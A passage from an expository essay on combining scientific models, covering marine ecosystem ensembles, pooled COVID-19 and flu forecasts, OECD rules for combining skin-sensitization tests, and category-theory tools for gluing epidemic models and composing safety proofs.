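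Spence and colleagues used the method to estimate what would happen to fish near the bottom of the North Sea if fishing stopped. The method's main limitation is that surveys can reveal the error the models share in a heavily fished sea, but that error may be different when nobody fishes. Researchers have to judge how far past errors are a guide to the new conditions, because this can't be determined from the models.

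### The marine ensemble FishMIP

The Fisheries and Marine Ecosystem Model Intercomparison Project (FishMIP) compares separately built ecosystem models, of the whole ocean and of particular regions, by running them with the same climate inputs. In 2019 Heike Lotze and colleagues combined six global ecosystem models with two climate models. In the average projection, the total mass of marine animals fell by 5 percent by the end of the century with low greenhouse gas emissions and by 17 percent with high emissions, or about 5 percent for each degree of warming. The standard deviations were 4 and 11 percentage points, so the size of the decline varied considerably between models. Animals high in the food chain declined the most. In 2021 Derek Tittensor and colleagues used newer climate models and projected steeper average declines.

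The spread of 11 points probably understates the uncertainty. The ecosystem models use ocean temperatures and plankton growth from the climate models, so if both climate models overestimate the loss of plankton, every ecosystem model starts with too little food. Running more ecosystem models with the same inputs would not correct this.

Testing the projections against data is difficult because nobody has measured the total mass of animals in the ocean over time. In 2025 Nina Rynne and colleagues published a framework for evaluating the FishMIP models and applied it to the global models that simulate fish catches. The models reproduced past catches better in the newer round of simulations than in the older, both globally and by region. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the climate projections. Catches depend heavily on how much people fish, so a model could match them and still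 respond wrongly to warming. Rynne and colleagues suggested extending the evaluation to the whole ensemble and to other quantities, such as the mass of fish in the sea.

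## Outbreak forecasts and chemical hazard tests

Epidemic forecasters learn whether a forecast was right within weeks, when health departments report new deaths and hospital admissions, while ecologists may wait decades to check a projection for the ocean. Forecasters have therefore been able to test the pooling of models far more thoroughly. Regulators deciding whether a chemical causes allergies also combine partial accounts of one process, using several laboratory tests. Both fields use fixed, written rules for combining the results, although Mitchell doubts that integration can follow a general procedure.

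### How a forecast hub pools predictions

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. It collected weekly forecasts from universities, companies, government agencies and individuals. Some teams modeled how infection spreads through a population, and others extrapolated recent trends. The hub could pool these different models because every team submitted the same kind of output, 23 quantiles for each place and week. A quantile is a number that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. If a team's 2.5 percent quantile for next week's deaths is 80 and its 97.5 percent quantile is 120, the team gives a 95 percent chance that deaths will fall between 80 and 120.

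At first the hub averaged the teams' numbers at each quantile. In July 2020 it switched to the median. Three invented forecasts show the difference:

| | 2.5% quantile | 50% quantile | 97.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Team B | 90 | 150 | 260 |
| Team C | 60 | 110 | 180 |
| Average | 77 | 120 | 187 |
| Median | 80 | 110 | 180 |

If a programming error made Team C's numbers ten times too high, the average of the teams' 50 percent quantiles would rise from 120 to 450, but the median would rise only from 110 to 150.

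Both methods can hide disagreement among teams. Suppose half the teams expect 95 to 105 deaths and the other half expect 195 to 205. Averaging the forecasts at each quantile gives 145 to 155, a range that no team considers likely. A linear pool averages the probabilities instead, so it gives each of the original ranges about a 50 percent chance. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* compares the two methods on flu forecasts and recommends choosing between them based on how they perform in the specific application.

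### Scores and turning points

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 of the hub's models on 79 weeks of US deaths, from April 2020 to October 2021. The 28 included the pooled forecast and a naive baseline, which predicted that next week's deaths would equal this week's and based its margin of error on past changes.

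Their score adds up two kinds of fault. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, it is

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed the interval

If a team's 50 percent interval is 40 to 60 and 70 people die, the score is the interval's width plus four times the distance by which it missed, or 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. An interval of 20 to 80 also scores 60, which is just its width, because it contains the outcome. Lower scores are better, and teams gain nothing by pretending to be more or less certain than they are. Cramer and colleagues combined the scores for many intervals and compared each model with the baseline, adjusting for how hard its forecasts were.

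The pooled forecast had the lowest error, 39 percent below the baseline's, and was the only one to beat the baseline in every location. Nine other models did no better than the baseline, and one had more than three times its error. Many were badly overconfident. Three models' 95 percent intervals contained the outcome only about a third of the time, whereas the pooled forecast's intervals contained it 90 percent of the time.

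The best single model was almost as accurate as the pooled forecast, with 37 percent less error than the baseline. But nobody could have known in advance which model would be best, and different models were most accurate in different phases of the pandemic. The pooled forecast ranked first less often than any other model, yet it ranked in the top half more than 75 percent of the time. A health department that has to choose one source in advance therefore has good reason to prefer the pooled forecast.

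The pooled forecast failed when officials most needed a warning. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and the pooled forecast had the same bias. During selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, its 95 percent intervals contained the outcome less than 80 percent of the time. Forecast errors four weeks ahead were about 76 percent larger than those one week ahead, and at longer range the models mostly underestimated the chance of an increase.

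Like the marine models, these models probably shared errors that pooling could not remove. Of the 28 models, 24 used reported cases, and only seven explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behavior would change. Cramer and colleagues warn, however, against judging forecasts only at turning points, because a model that predicted a surge every week would then appear very accurate.

### Flu and COVID-19 since 2024

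CDC has run a similar project for flu, called FluSight, since 2013. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, used three seasons of hospital admissions to test six ways of giving more weight to teams that had recently done well. In each season, at least one of the six beat the plain median, but not always the same one. Nationally, the best method in 2024–25 was an average weighted by the previous two weeks' performance, which had 20 percent less error than the median. In 2022–23, the same method had 2.3 times the median's error.

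The 2024–25 season had several peaks and rapid changes, which may have favored methods that adjust quickly. A longer memory probably works better in a steadier season, but forecasters don't know at the start which kind they will get. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the plain median may still be the best choice for now.

The pooled forecast does not always beat the best single model. In the 2024–25 flu scores in the forecasting group Delphi's *Season Summary 2025*, one model had about 9 percent less error than the pooled forecast. But *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* finds that no type of model was consistently best, while the pooled forecast was among the top performers every year.

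The problem with turning points has persisted. The 2025–26 flu season had two waves, with type A peaking in late December and type B in March, according to IZ Summit Partners' *Immunize Weekly Summary* (2026). CDC warned in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 14, 2026* (2026) that forecasts had become less accurate while admissions were rising, although that week's pool combined 36 forecasts from 29 groups. In *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 25, 2026* (2026), it again reported lower accuracy during rapid changes, even though the pool had grown to 41 forecasts.

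### Forecasts and conditional projections

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a projection is a claim about what would happen under stated conditions, such as the arrival of a new viral variant. Observers can score a forecast once the outcome is known, but they can test a projection directly only if its conditions come true. In practice the distinction is often unclear. The COVID-19 hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behavior, but Cramer and colleagues report that most teams' predictions depended on particular assumptions about both.

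For CDC's 2024–25 winter outlook, its modelers set out two COVID-19 scenarios in August 2024, which differed in their estimates of the size of the summer wave. One projected a peak of 7.2 to 9.7 weekly hospital admissions per 100,000 people, and the other 4.2 to 5.8. CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* puts the actual peak at 4.2 or 5.5, depending on the surveillance system, so the lower scenario appears to have been right.

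But the August outlook also assumed that a variant able to evade much of people's immunity would emerge by November, and none did. The lower scenario matched the outcome even though this assumption was false, so the match does little to confirm the model behind it. In December, CDC added separate scenarios with and without such a variant. The scenario without one implied a winter wave much smaller than the summer wave, or no substantial wave at all. The winter wave was smaller, and this was a better test because no such variant had emerged.

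The same outlook shows that a forecast of a total can be right when the forecasts of its parts are wrong. Experts expected the combined peak for COVID-19, flu and RSV (a common respiratory virus) to be similar to or lower than the previous winter's, and it was 19.3 admissions per 100,000, down from 21. They had also expected flu to peak no higher than the previous winter, but the country had its first high-severity flu season since 2017–18. Lower peaks for the other two diseases made up the difference. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports a similar pattern a year later, when the overall peak was in the expected range but the individual diseases did not behave as expected. The total may be enough for a hospital to decide how many beds to prepare, but not how much flu medicine to order.

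### Seventeen models of one county

Officials often have to choose between policies and need projections of what each would do. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment from mid-2020 in which 16 groups applied 17 models to the same decision. An imaginary US county of 100,000 people had closed its nonessential workplaces and recorded 180 cases and six deaths by May 15. It could reopen them at once, two weeks after cases peaked, or when cases fell to 5 percent of the peak, or it could keep them closed for six months. The groups projected infections, deaths, peak hospital admissions, the chance of a new outbreak and the number of days workplaces would be closed.

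Shea and colleagues used a linear pool, so disagreements between the models widened the pooled projection. These were the middle estimates:

| Policy | Reduction in infections, compared with reopening at once | Days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 82% | 184 |
| Reopen at 5% of peak | 66% | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after peak | 46% | 96 |

The individual models generally ranked the policies in the same order but disagreed widely about the number of infections. Shea and colleagues had not expected the rankings to agree, because little was known then about how well closures worked. But the policies differed mainly in how long workplaces stayed closed, and any model in which closures reduce contact between people will tend to favor longer closures. Robustness analysis would trace the agreement to this shared assumption, so the agreement adds little evidence for the ranking beyond the assumption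 itself.

The ranking also could not settle the decision, because ranking the options by days closed gave exactly the reverse order. A county official has to know how many infections another month of closure would prevent, and the models differed on that number. Shea and colleagues had hoped that reopening once cases fell to 5 percent of the peak might protect health almost as well as staying closed, but in the pooled results it did not.

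The pool was more useful for estimating risks. Its middle estimates of peak hospital admissions were similar for staying closed and for reopening two weeks after the peak. But the chance of needing more than the county's 200 beds was 11 percent with closure and 34 percent with reopening. A typical single model showed less than half of the pool's uncertainty, so an official who relied on one would probably have been too confident in its estimates.

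Shea and colleagues later compared the projections with 84 real counties of similar size that had stayed closed. The median county had 48 deaths, against a projection of 73. Half of the counties had between 27 and 71 deaths, well inside the projected range of 12 to 228. The comparison only weakly supports the projection for staying closed, because the projected range is so wide, and it does not test the other three policies.

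### Misread questions

Some of the first-round disagreement came from how the groups counted days of workplace closure, not from the epidemic itself. A closure from May 15 to November 15 lasts 184 days, but the groups gave widely different figures. Some had counted from the first stay-at-home order, others from the declaration of an emergency, and one had adjusted for businesses that stayed open.

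An independent facilitator then led a discussion in which every group saw all the results without knowing who had produced the others. Anonymity made it harder to defer to a famous team or drift toward a consensus. The groups agreed on definitions, shared data and ran their models again, and this time they all gave the same number of days. The discussion also exposed a flaw in one policy, which allowed reopening when cases fell to 1 percent of the peak. Cases never fell that far in several models, so the organizers raised the threshold to 5 percent.

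Most of the disagreement about infections remained after the second round. This disagreement was more likely to reflect real uncertainty about the virus and people's behavior, although Shea and colleagues acknowledge that some misunderstandings persisted. They could not trace the remaining differences to any particular feature of the models.

Brigandt's advice to begin with a shared problem is harder to follow than it sounds. Sixteen groups received the same written question but interpreted it in several different ways. If the organizers had pooled the first-round answers without a discussion, they would have mistaken different readings of the word "closed" for uncertainty about the effects of closing.

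### From partial tests to a verdict on a chemical

Some chemicals in cosmetics, glues and other products make people allergic when they touch the skin. Toxicologists call this skin sensitization. For decades they tested for it mainly on guinea pigs and mice. To replace the animal tests, they broke sensitization into steps they could study separately.

An adverse outcome pathway is a standard description of how a chemical causes harm, as a sequence of measurable key events. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose member governments agree on common methods for testing chemicals, published one for skin sensitization in 2013. *Reduced specificity for the local lymph node assay for lipophilic chemicals* lists its four key events and a test for each:

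1. The chemical binds to proteins in the skin. The DPRA test measures how much of a short protein fragment, or peptide, it uses up in a test tube.
2. It activates skin cells. The KeratinoSens test uses cells that toxicologists have engineered to produce a light-emitting enzyme when this happens.
3. It activates dendritic cells, which alert the immune system. The h-CLAT test measures two markers on the surface of similar cells, CD54 and CD86.
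4. Immune cells multiply in the lymph nodes. The local lymph node assay measures this in live mice.

*Standardisation and international adoption of defined approaches for skin sensitisation* (Casati, Asturiol and colleagues, 2022) explains that no single non-animal test could replace the mouse test for skin sensitization. In 2021 the OECD therefore adopted Guideline 497, its first guideline to combine tests by a fixed rule. Under the simplest rule it allows, a chemical counts as a sensitizer if at least two of three tests are positive, and does not if at least two are negative.

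The rule must also handle results near a cut-off, which could easily fall on the other side if a laboratory repeated the test. OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) gives a borderline range for each test. For the DPRA, the cut-off is an average peptide loss of 6.38 percent, with a range of 4.95 to 8.32 percent. For KeratinoSens, it is a 1.5-fold increase in the enzyme, with a range of 1.35 to 1.67. For CD86, it is 150 percent of the level in untreated cells, with a range of 122 to 184 percent.

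Suppose a new fragrance ingredient uses up 22 percent of the peptide, which is clearly positive, and raises the enzyme 1.2-fold, which is clearly negative. The third test then decides. If CD54 stays low, the verdict depends on CD86:

| CD86 reading | Third test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | Positive | Sensitizer |
| 160 | Borderline positive | Inconclusive |
| 130 | Borderline negative | Inconclusive |
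| 100 | Negative | Not a sensitizer |

Depending on the regulator's needs, the OECD also permits a variant that counts borderline positives as positive. Under that variant, the ingredient would count as a sensitizer with a reading of 160. Choosing between the two means deciding how cautious to be, which no further test of the ingredient could settle.

### How accurate the rule is

The OECD compared the rule and the separate tests with results from human volunteers. The table shows the share of known sensitizers that each method identified, the share of non-sensitizers that it cleared, and the average of the two:

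| Method | Sensitizers identified | Non-sensitizers cleared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse test | 94% | 22% | 58% |
| DPRA | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| KeratinoSens | 71% | 82% | 76% |
| h-CLAT | 87% | 55% | 71% |
| Two out of three, all results | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Two out of three, conclusive results only | 89% | 88% | 88% |

The rule did much better overall than the mouse test, which rarely missed a sensitizer but raised many false alarms. But the rule was hardly better than its best component, the DPRA, until the toxicologists set aside borderline results, so most of its advantage over the DPRA comes from leaving doubtful cases unclassified. The default rule left 34 of 168 reference chemicals (20 percent) unclassified.

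When the rule gave a conclusive result, it correctly classified 82 percent of sensitizers and 85 percent of non-sensitizers, judged against mouse tests. With borderline results included, it identified only 74 percent of sensitizers. If the three tests had missed chemicals independently, agreement between two of the three would have identified about 83 percent, so the tests tend to miss the same chemicals.

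But some of these misses may be errors in the mouse test. The OECD found that most of the mouse test's false alarms involved oily chemicals, and the laboratory tests also disagree with it most often about those. If the mouse results were wrong, the laboratory tests' shared results were correct. Human data could show which results are right, but they are scarce. The toxicologists compiled 2,277 results from human tests going back to the 1950s, and most did not give a clear yes or no, largely because researchers had usually tried only one dose. The toxicologists could classify only 66 chemicals, 11 of them as non-sensitizers, so a single chemical can change the figures for non-sensitizers by about 9 percentage points or more.

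The reliability of a verdict also depends on the proportion of sensitizers among the chemicals tested. In the mouse data, 80 percent of the reference chemicals are sensitizers. With the accuracy found there, a positive verdict would be right 96 percent of the time and a negative one only 54 percent. If a company applied the same rule and tests to ingredients of which only 20 percent were sensitizers, a positive verdict would be right 58 percent of the time and a negative one 95 percent.

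Toxicologists also have to ask whether the rule applies to a substance at all, because they developed it mainly for single chemicals. *A proposed evaluation of new approach methodologies for dermal toxicity assessment* treats its suitability for plant extracts, which are complex mixtures, as an open question. Some chemicals become sensitizers only after they react with air or the body transforms them. The tests reproduce these changes poorly if at all, but this expected weakness has not proved serious. The rule identified 19 of the 23 such chemicals that it could classify.

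### Is this an algorithm for integration?

Guideline 497 looks like a counterexample to Mitchell's claim that integration has no algorithm. Two laboratories that obtain the same readings and use the same version of the rule must reach the same verdict, and neither has to consult an expert. Mitchell accepts mechanical rules where causes simply add up, but the causes of skin sensitization do not, because each key event helps to bring about the next.

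She could reply that experts did the integrating beforehand. The OECD convened a group in 2018 that took three years to choose the reference chemicals, resolve conflicting results and agree on how to handle borderline readings. Another rule in the guideline also estimates how strong a sensitizer is, and the group lowered its cutoff score for a strong one from 7 to 6. These decisions apply only to skin sensitization, so toxicologists who wanted to combine tests for liver damage would have to repeat much of the work.

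The rule also combines test results without combining explanations. If every key event is a necessary step toward an allergy, a chemical that really fails to bind to proteins should never cause one. With perfect tests, the right rule would therefore be three out of three. Two out of three makes sense only because each test is sometimes wrong, and the rule does not explain how binding to a protein leads to the activation of a cell. Similarly, pooling forecasts by taking the median of their death counts does not explain why people died.

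These replies defend Mitchell's claim about explanation, but her claim is too broad if it also covers prediction. A fixed rule can work well when the same question recurs, the right answers to many past cases are known, and new cases resemble the old ones. Taking the median forecast has worked for both COVID-19 and flu without a separate theory of either disease. Such rules become unreliable when past cases are few or unlike the new one, as with turning points in an epidemic or plant extracts in toxicology tests. A rule cannot determine whether a new case is of the kind for which it has worked, so someone still has to judge that.

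### From molecule to population

Knowing that a chemical is a sensitizer does not tell a regulator how many people it will harm. That takes a chain of models running from the molecule to the cell, the body and the population, and each link has to pass a quantity to the next. For a skin allergen, the chain looks like this:

| Level | What it passes on | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule | How readily the chemical binds to proteins | Measured in a test tube |
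| Cell | The concentration that activates cells | Measured in a dish |
| Body | The dose that sensitizes a person | Estimated from other chemicals |
| Population | The number of people who become allergic | Depends on who uses the product and how much |

Since 2025, Guideline 497 has included a method for estimating a chemical's effect on people from tests on cells. According to Unilever's *SARA-ICE Defined Approach added to OECD skin sensitization guideline* (2025), a statistical model uses the test results to estimate the dose that has a 1 percent chance of sensitizing a person. Unilever, a consumer-goods company that helped develop the model, reports that it draws on data for more than 400 chemicals. Toxicologists apply a chemical directly to cells in a dish, but skin blocks part of what touches it. The model can allow for this difference only to the extent that a new chemical behaves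 like the ones in its data.

The last step needs data from outside the guideline. If the estimated dose is 100 micrograms per square centimeter and a lotion leaves 1 microgram, users seem to have a hundredfold margin. But the margin shrinks if they apply the lotion several times a day or use other products with the same ingredient, habits that no test on cells can detect.

In CDC's COVID-19 outlook, by contrast, the weakest estimate was at the start of the chain, where the modelers had to predict how far mutations in the virus's proteins would let a future variant evade immunity. The variant did not yet exist to be measured, so they relied on the timing of earlier variants, and their prediction was wrong. They used data from the previous season to estimate that vaccines were 43 to 52 percent effective at preventing hospital admission. This estimate held up well, as early studies of older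 adults found 45 to 46 percent. They had to infer the size of the summer wave from indirect data because most hospitals were not required to report admissions at the time. Winter admissions, the final quantity, came from direct counts.

Small errors in the links can combine into a large one. If four links are each typically off by a factor of two, the final estimate is typically off by a factor of about four when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 16 when they all point the same way. For COVID-19, such an error soon shows up in weekly hospital admissions, and CDC revised its scenarios within months. For a new cosmetic ingredient, the equivalent check would be the number of people who visit clinics with an allergy to it, which doctors can count only after the product has been on sale.

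## Formal languages for joining models

Guideline 497 and the forecast hubs combine the results of tests and models. Some mathematicians want to join the models themselves by a fixed procedure, without replacing them with a single theory. They are developing a shared mathematical language in which modelers can write differential equations, random processes and other kinds of model, and connect them. Much of it comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things relate and combine.

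Combining models by hand is slow and error-prone. *Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams* (Baez, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that users of existing epidemic software either export results from one model into another or build a third model that contains both. *An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling* (Libkind, Baas and colleagues, 2022) adds that a small change to one part of a model can require edits throughout the code.

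### Petri nets

A Petri net is a diagram of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) explains that a transition can fire only if its input places contain the required tokens, and that firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the output places.

In a simple epidemic model, each token is a person, and the places are S (susceptible), I (infected) and R (recovered). The infection transition takes one token from S and one from I and puts two in I. The recovery transition moves one token from I to R. If a town has 900 susceptible and 100 infected people, one infection leaves 899 susceptible and 101 infected.

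The diagram does not show how fast anything happens, so modelers can use it in several ways. One is to work out which arrangements of tokens are possible. With no tokens in I, for example, infection can never fire, so no outbreak can start.

They can also turn the diagram into differential equations with the law of mass action, under which a transition's rate is proportional to the product of the amounts in its input places:

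dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the infection rate for each pair of a susceptible and an infected person, and γ is the recovery rate.

They can instead treat each firing as a random event. The model is then a Markov process, in which the chance of the next event depends only on the present state. Suppose β is 0.0005 per day, γ is 0.1 per day, and one person in a town of 1,000 is infected. The chance that this person recovers before infecting anyone, which ends the outbreak, is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0005 × 999), or about 17 percent. In the differential equations, the number of infected people always rises from this starting point.

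Epidemiologists more often draw stock-and-flow diagrams, in which flows move people between boxes called stocks. The rate of a flow can follow any formula, so these diagrams can describe processes that don't follow the law of mass action, such as a clinic that vaccinates at most 50 people a day.

### Gluing two models together

An ordinary Petri net describes an isolated system. To make it an open system, the modeler lists the places that it can share with other models. Suppose a second net has a place S for susceptible people, a place V for vaccinated people, and a transition that moves people from S to V at rate ν:

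dS/dt = −νS

dV/dt = νS

The modeler can glue the two nets along S, so that both transitions draw on the same people. The software then produces the equations for the combined model:

dS/dt = −βSI − νS

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

dV/dt = νS

With 900 susceptible and 100 infected people, infection removes 0.0005 × 900 × 100 = 45 people from S per day. If ν is 0.01 per day, vaccination removes another 9, so S falls by 54 per day.

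The procedure adds the two rates of change. *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025) calls this a "nontrivial decision" and defends it by analogy with forces on an object and with chemical reactions that produce the same substance. Adding rates is an example of what Mitchell calls integration by mechanical rules. The rule works as long as each process runs at the rate its own model gives. It would fail here if the same nurses vaccinated people and cared for the sick, because a large outbreak would then slow vaccination.

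A modeler must translate models of different kinds into a common form before joining them. Libkind and colleagues built a malaria model from three parts, one each for infected people, infected mosquitoes and the bites between them. In one version, the biting part included a delay while the parasite develops in the mosquito, so they rewrote the other two parts as delay equations that do not depend on past values, then joined all three.

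### Splitting the model by age

A disease model may need to separate children from adults because they differ in how many people they meet and how often they are vaccinated. To split a model into groups, Libkind and colleagues label each transition as a contact between two people, a change in one person's disease status, or a move between groups. They then draw a small net for the groups, using the same labels. The software pairs every place in the disease model with every group, and every transition with the transitions in the small net that have the same label.

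Let 1 stand for children and 2 for adults, and let β₁₂ be the rate at which infected adults infect children. The glued model then gives these equations for children:

dS₁/dt = −S₁(β₁₁I₁ + β₁₂I₂) − ν₁S₁

dI₁/dt = S₁(β₁₁I₁ + β₁₂I₂) − γ₁I₁

dR₁/dt = γ₁I₁

dV₁/dt = ν₁S₁

The equations for adults are the same with 1 and 2 exchanged.

Suppose the 900 susceptible people are 300 children and 600 adults, and the 100 infected people are 60 children and 40 adults. If all four infection rates are 0.0005, the model predicts 15 new infections a day among children and 30 among adults, the same total of 45 as before. If children infect one another at twice that rate, it predicts 24 among children and 54 in total.

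The software writes the equations, but somebody has to measure the rates in them. Splitting the town into two groups has increased the number of rates from three to eight, and with ten age groups there would be 120. Levins described this obstacle in 1966, and automation can worsen it by making large models so easy to write.

### What the mathematics guarantees

Baez and colleagues proved that the equations of a glued diagram follow entirely from its parts and the list of stocks they share. A modeler can glue the diagrams and then write the equations, or write the equations for each part and then add them. Both methods give dS/dt = −βSI − νS for the example above. Libkind and colleagues add that modelers can glue several parts in any order, and split a model by age and by region in either order, without changing the result.

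In the differential equations, infection and vaccination both act on S at every instant, so the modeler does not have to choose which acts first. The number of people each process removes from S still depends on β and ν. In the whole-cell simulations, by contrast, the result could depend on which submodel used the ATP first.

*Double Categories of Open Systems* proves a similar theorem about steady states, in which nothing changes over time. Anyone who knows the possible steady states of each part, and the inflows and outflows that go with them, can work out the steady states of the whole. The theorem does not cover whether the whole returns to a steady state after a disturbance.

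### What the modeler still has to check

These theorems are about diagrams and equations. Libkind and colleagues write that their work does not cover how their models correspond to real-world phenomena.

The most basic risk is that two models use the same word differently. In the infection model, "susceptible" means able to catch the disease. In a vaccination model, it might mean everyone who has not been vaccinated, including people who have recovered. If 600 people have never been infected and 300 have recovered, the first model should start with S = 600 and the second with S = 900. The software can glue the two places together anyway, and a modeler who then starts with 900 overstates the number of people at risk by half.

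Labels can prevent some of these mistakes. Libkind and colleagues describe a set of labels for insect-borne diseases, under which every place contains either hosts or insects. Software can then reject a model that glues a human population to a mosquito population, or that includes a transition turning people into mosquitoes. But both versions of "susceptible" describe humans, so they would pass this check. The labels also rule out infection from one person to another, so they would be wrong for Zika, which spreads through sex as well as through mosquitoes.

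If neither model includes a cause, the combined model won't include it either. In the example, this means that vaccinated people can't be infected. Libkind and colleagues avoided this problem in a larger model by adding a third part that describes how unvaccinated and vaccinated people infect each other, but they had to know that this part was needed.

Baez and colleagues joined smaller models to build a simplified version of a COVID-19 model that the Canadian province of Saskatchewan used for daily reporting. One part covers infection and hospital care, another vaccination, and another people who never develop symptoms. In their equations, vaccinated people can catch the virus, but people without symptoms never pass it on. They left out this transmission to keep the example simple, and they acknowledge the omission, which could matter a great deal in a model used for planning.

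Wrong numbers can also mislead modelers who have joined the parts correctly. In one version of their malaria model, Libkind and colleagues used a mass-action formula for bites, and the infection died out. They concluded that mass action did not fit observations, but their numbers explain the result better. They assumed 2,000 people, 0.3 bites per mosquito per day and a 0.55 chance that an infected mosquito's bite infects someone, so an infected mosquito should infect about 0.165 people a day at first. They divided this rate by 2,000, which would be right if their formula also multiplied by the number of susceptible people, but it did not.

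For these numbers, Ross's threshold quantity R is about 7.4, so malaria should spread. With the biting rates corrected, the mass-action version fails in the opposite way. Infections grow without limit because the formula does not account for the falling number of people left to infect.

Libkind and colleagues fitted their model of vaccinated and unvaccinated people to five months of COVID-19 data from the US state of Georgia. The fit implied an initial population that was wrong by about a factor of ten. They suggest that such a mismatch could prompt a modeler to revise one of the model's parts, which is easier when the parts are still separate.

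### Proving that the parts are safe together

Engineers often want to prove that a system will stay within safe limits, but a proof for one part usually depends on how the parts connected to it behave. In 1985 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed assume-guarantee reasoning to handle this dependence. For each part, an engineer states an assumption about its inputs and proves a guarantee about its behavior under that assumption. The engineer then checks that the parts' guarantees satisfy one another's assumptions.

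Suppose two towns have x and y infected people this week, and next week they will have at most

x′ = 0.5x + 0.2y + 20

y′ = 0.6y + 0.3x + 30

The first town's modelers assume that y is at most 150 and prove that x will stay at or below 100, because 50 + 30 + 20 = 100. The second town's modelers assume that x is at most 100 and prove that y will stay at or below 150, because 90 + 30 + 30 = 150. Each team proves what the other assumes, so if both towns start within their limits, they stay there indefinitely. The argument is not circular, because each week's limits depend only on those of the week before.

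The proof can fail even when the towns are safe. If the second town's modelers could prove only that y stays below 200, the first town's calculation would give an upper limit of 50 + 40 + 20 = 110. A proof that succeeds when the towns may be unsafe is more dangerous. If y counts only confirmed cases and half of all infections go unconfirmed, 150 cases mean 300 infected people, and the first town could reach 50 + 60 + 20 = 130. Both towns' calculations would still be correct, but the interface assumption that the towns count the same thing would be false.

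Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, express this method in category theory. They noticed that a component and its safety proof have the same structure. A component has a state, an output and a rule for how inputs change the state. Its proof has a safe range for the state, a guarantee about the output, and an argument that permitted inputs keep the state within that range. The diagram that connects the components can therefore also connect their proofs, provided the guarantees fit the assumptions. They adapt the method to ordinary machines, Markov processes and differential equations.

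They also use it to prove stability, meaning that a system returns to its resting state after a disturbance. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the resting state and falls whenever the undisturbed system is in any other state. One example is the energy of a pendulum with friction. An engineer who finds such a function can prove stability without solving the system's equations.

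Two stable parts can be unstable together. Suppose two hormones each decay toward their normal levels, but an excess of either one stimulates production of the other. If x and y are the excesses, then

dx/dt = −x + ky

dy/dt = −y + kx

Either excess decays if the other is zero. Adding the two equations shows that the total excess changes at the rate −(1 − k)(x + y). If both excesses are 10 units, the total falls at 10 units per hour when k is 0.5 and rises at 20 units per hour when k is 2.

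Capucci and Myers track this with a quantity they call slack. In the hormone example, the connections use up a fraction k of the hormones' tendency to return to normal, and the combined proof works only if k is less than 1. The slacks add up when engineers connect many parts, so the engineers can check whether enough stability remains. Capucci and Myers apply this only to one system that feeds into another without feedback, a case the mathematician Eduardo Sontag had already covered. They leave practical software to later work. They also want to extend the method from requirements that a system stay within limits to requirements about patterns over time, such as that every surge in infections eventually ends.

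Under another of their rules, a proof about a simple model also holds for a more detailed one if the detailed model matches the simple one exactly when some of its detail is ignored. The model with two age groups meets this condition when all the rates are equal, because the combined totals for children and adults then follow the original equations. If children infect one another twice as fast, the totals no longer follow those equations, and the proof does not carry over. Few simplifications in biology are exact, so this rule will rarely apply without some allowance for error.

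### ARIA's common language and CatColab

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supported Capucci and Myers through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program. The program aims to use AI to model and verify critical software and infrastructure, and has started with cybersecurity. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says the theorists' goal is to build a "common substrate" in which people can express and combine specialized modeling languages. She argues that choosing any one existing language would limit what the program can model, because real systems mix digital control with continuous physical processes, and predictable parts with random ones.

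The language also has to represent Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. A Bayesian modeler assigns probabilities to everything uncertain, whereas Knightian uncertainty is the kind to which no single probability can be assigned. Suppose a hospital has a 5 percent chance of running out of beds if no new variant of a virus arrives and a 30 percent chance if one does. A modeler who gives the variant a 20 percent chance gets an overall risk of 10 percent, but one with no basis for that 20 percent can conclude only that the risk is between 5 and 30 percent. If that range feeds into another model, the modeler has to pass on all of it, because the midpoint alone would hide the worst case.

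ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active. Their approaches include Petri nets and several other kinds of diagram. ARIA wants the projects to lead to a single, dissertation-length definition of the language. For epidemiology and ecology, Ammann suggests that ARIA's program may have to verify that models are consistent rather than correct.

One existing tool is CatColab, a website where several people can build a model together. Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) describes the first version, which had five modeling languages, including one for gene regulation and one for stock-and-flow diagrams. Users can now also build Petri nets and run them as differential equations or as random processes. Since the release of Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) in June, users can join models together in all of CatColab's languages. For example,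 a user can build one general predator-prey model and use it twice in a food chain, for rabbits eating grass and foxes eating rabbits. Simulations of individual animals, or of substances spreading through space, are planned but not yet available.

Translating between the languages is harder. The Topos Institute said in 2024 that it did not claim such translations would be faithful. A stock-and-flow diagram can include links that show which stocks affect which flows, but converting it to a simpler diagram of causes removes those links. To translate it back, the software would have to link every stock to every flow or include no links at all, and neither result would necessarily match the original.

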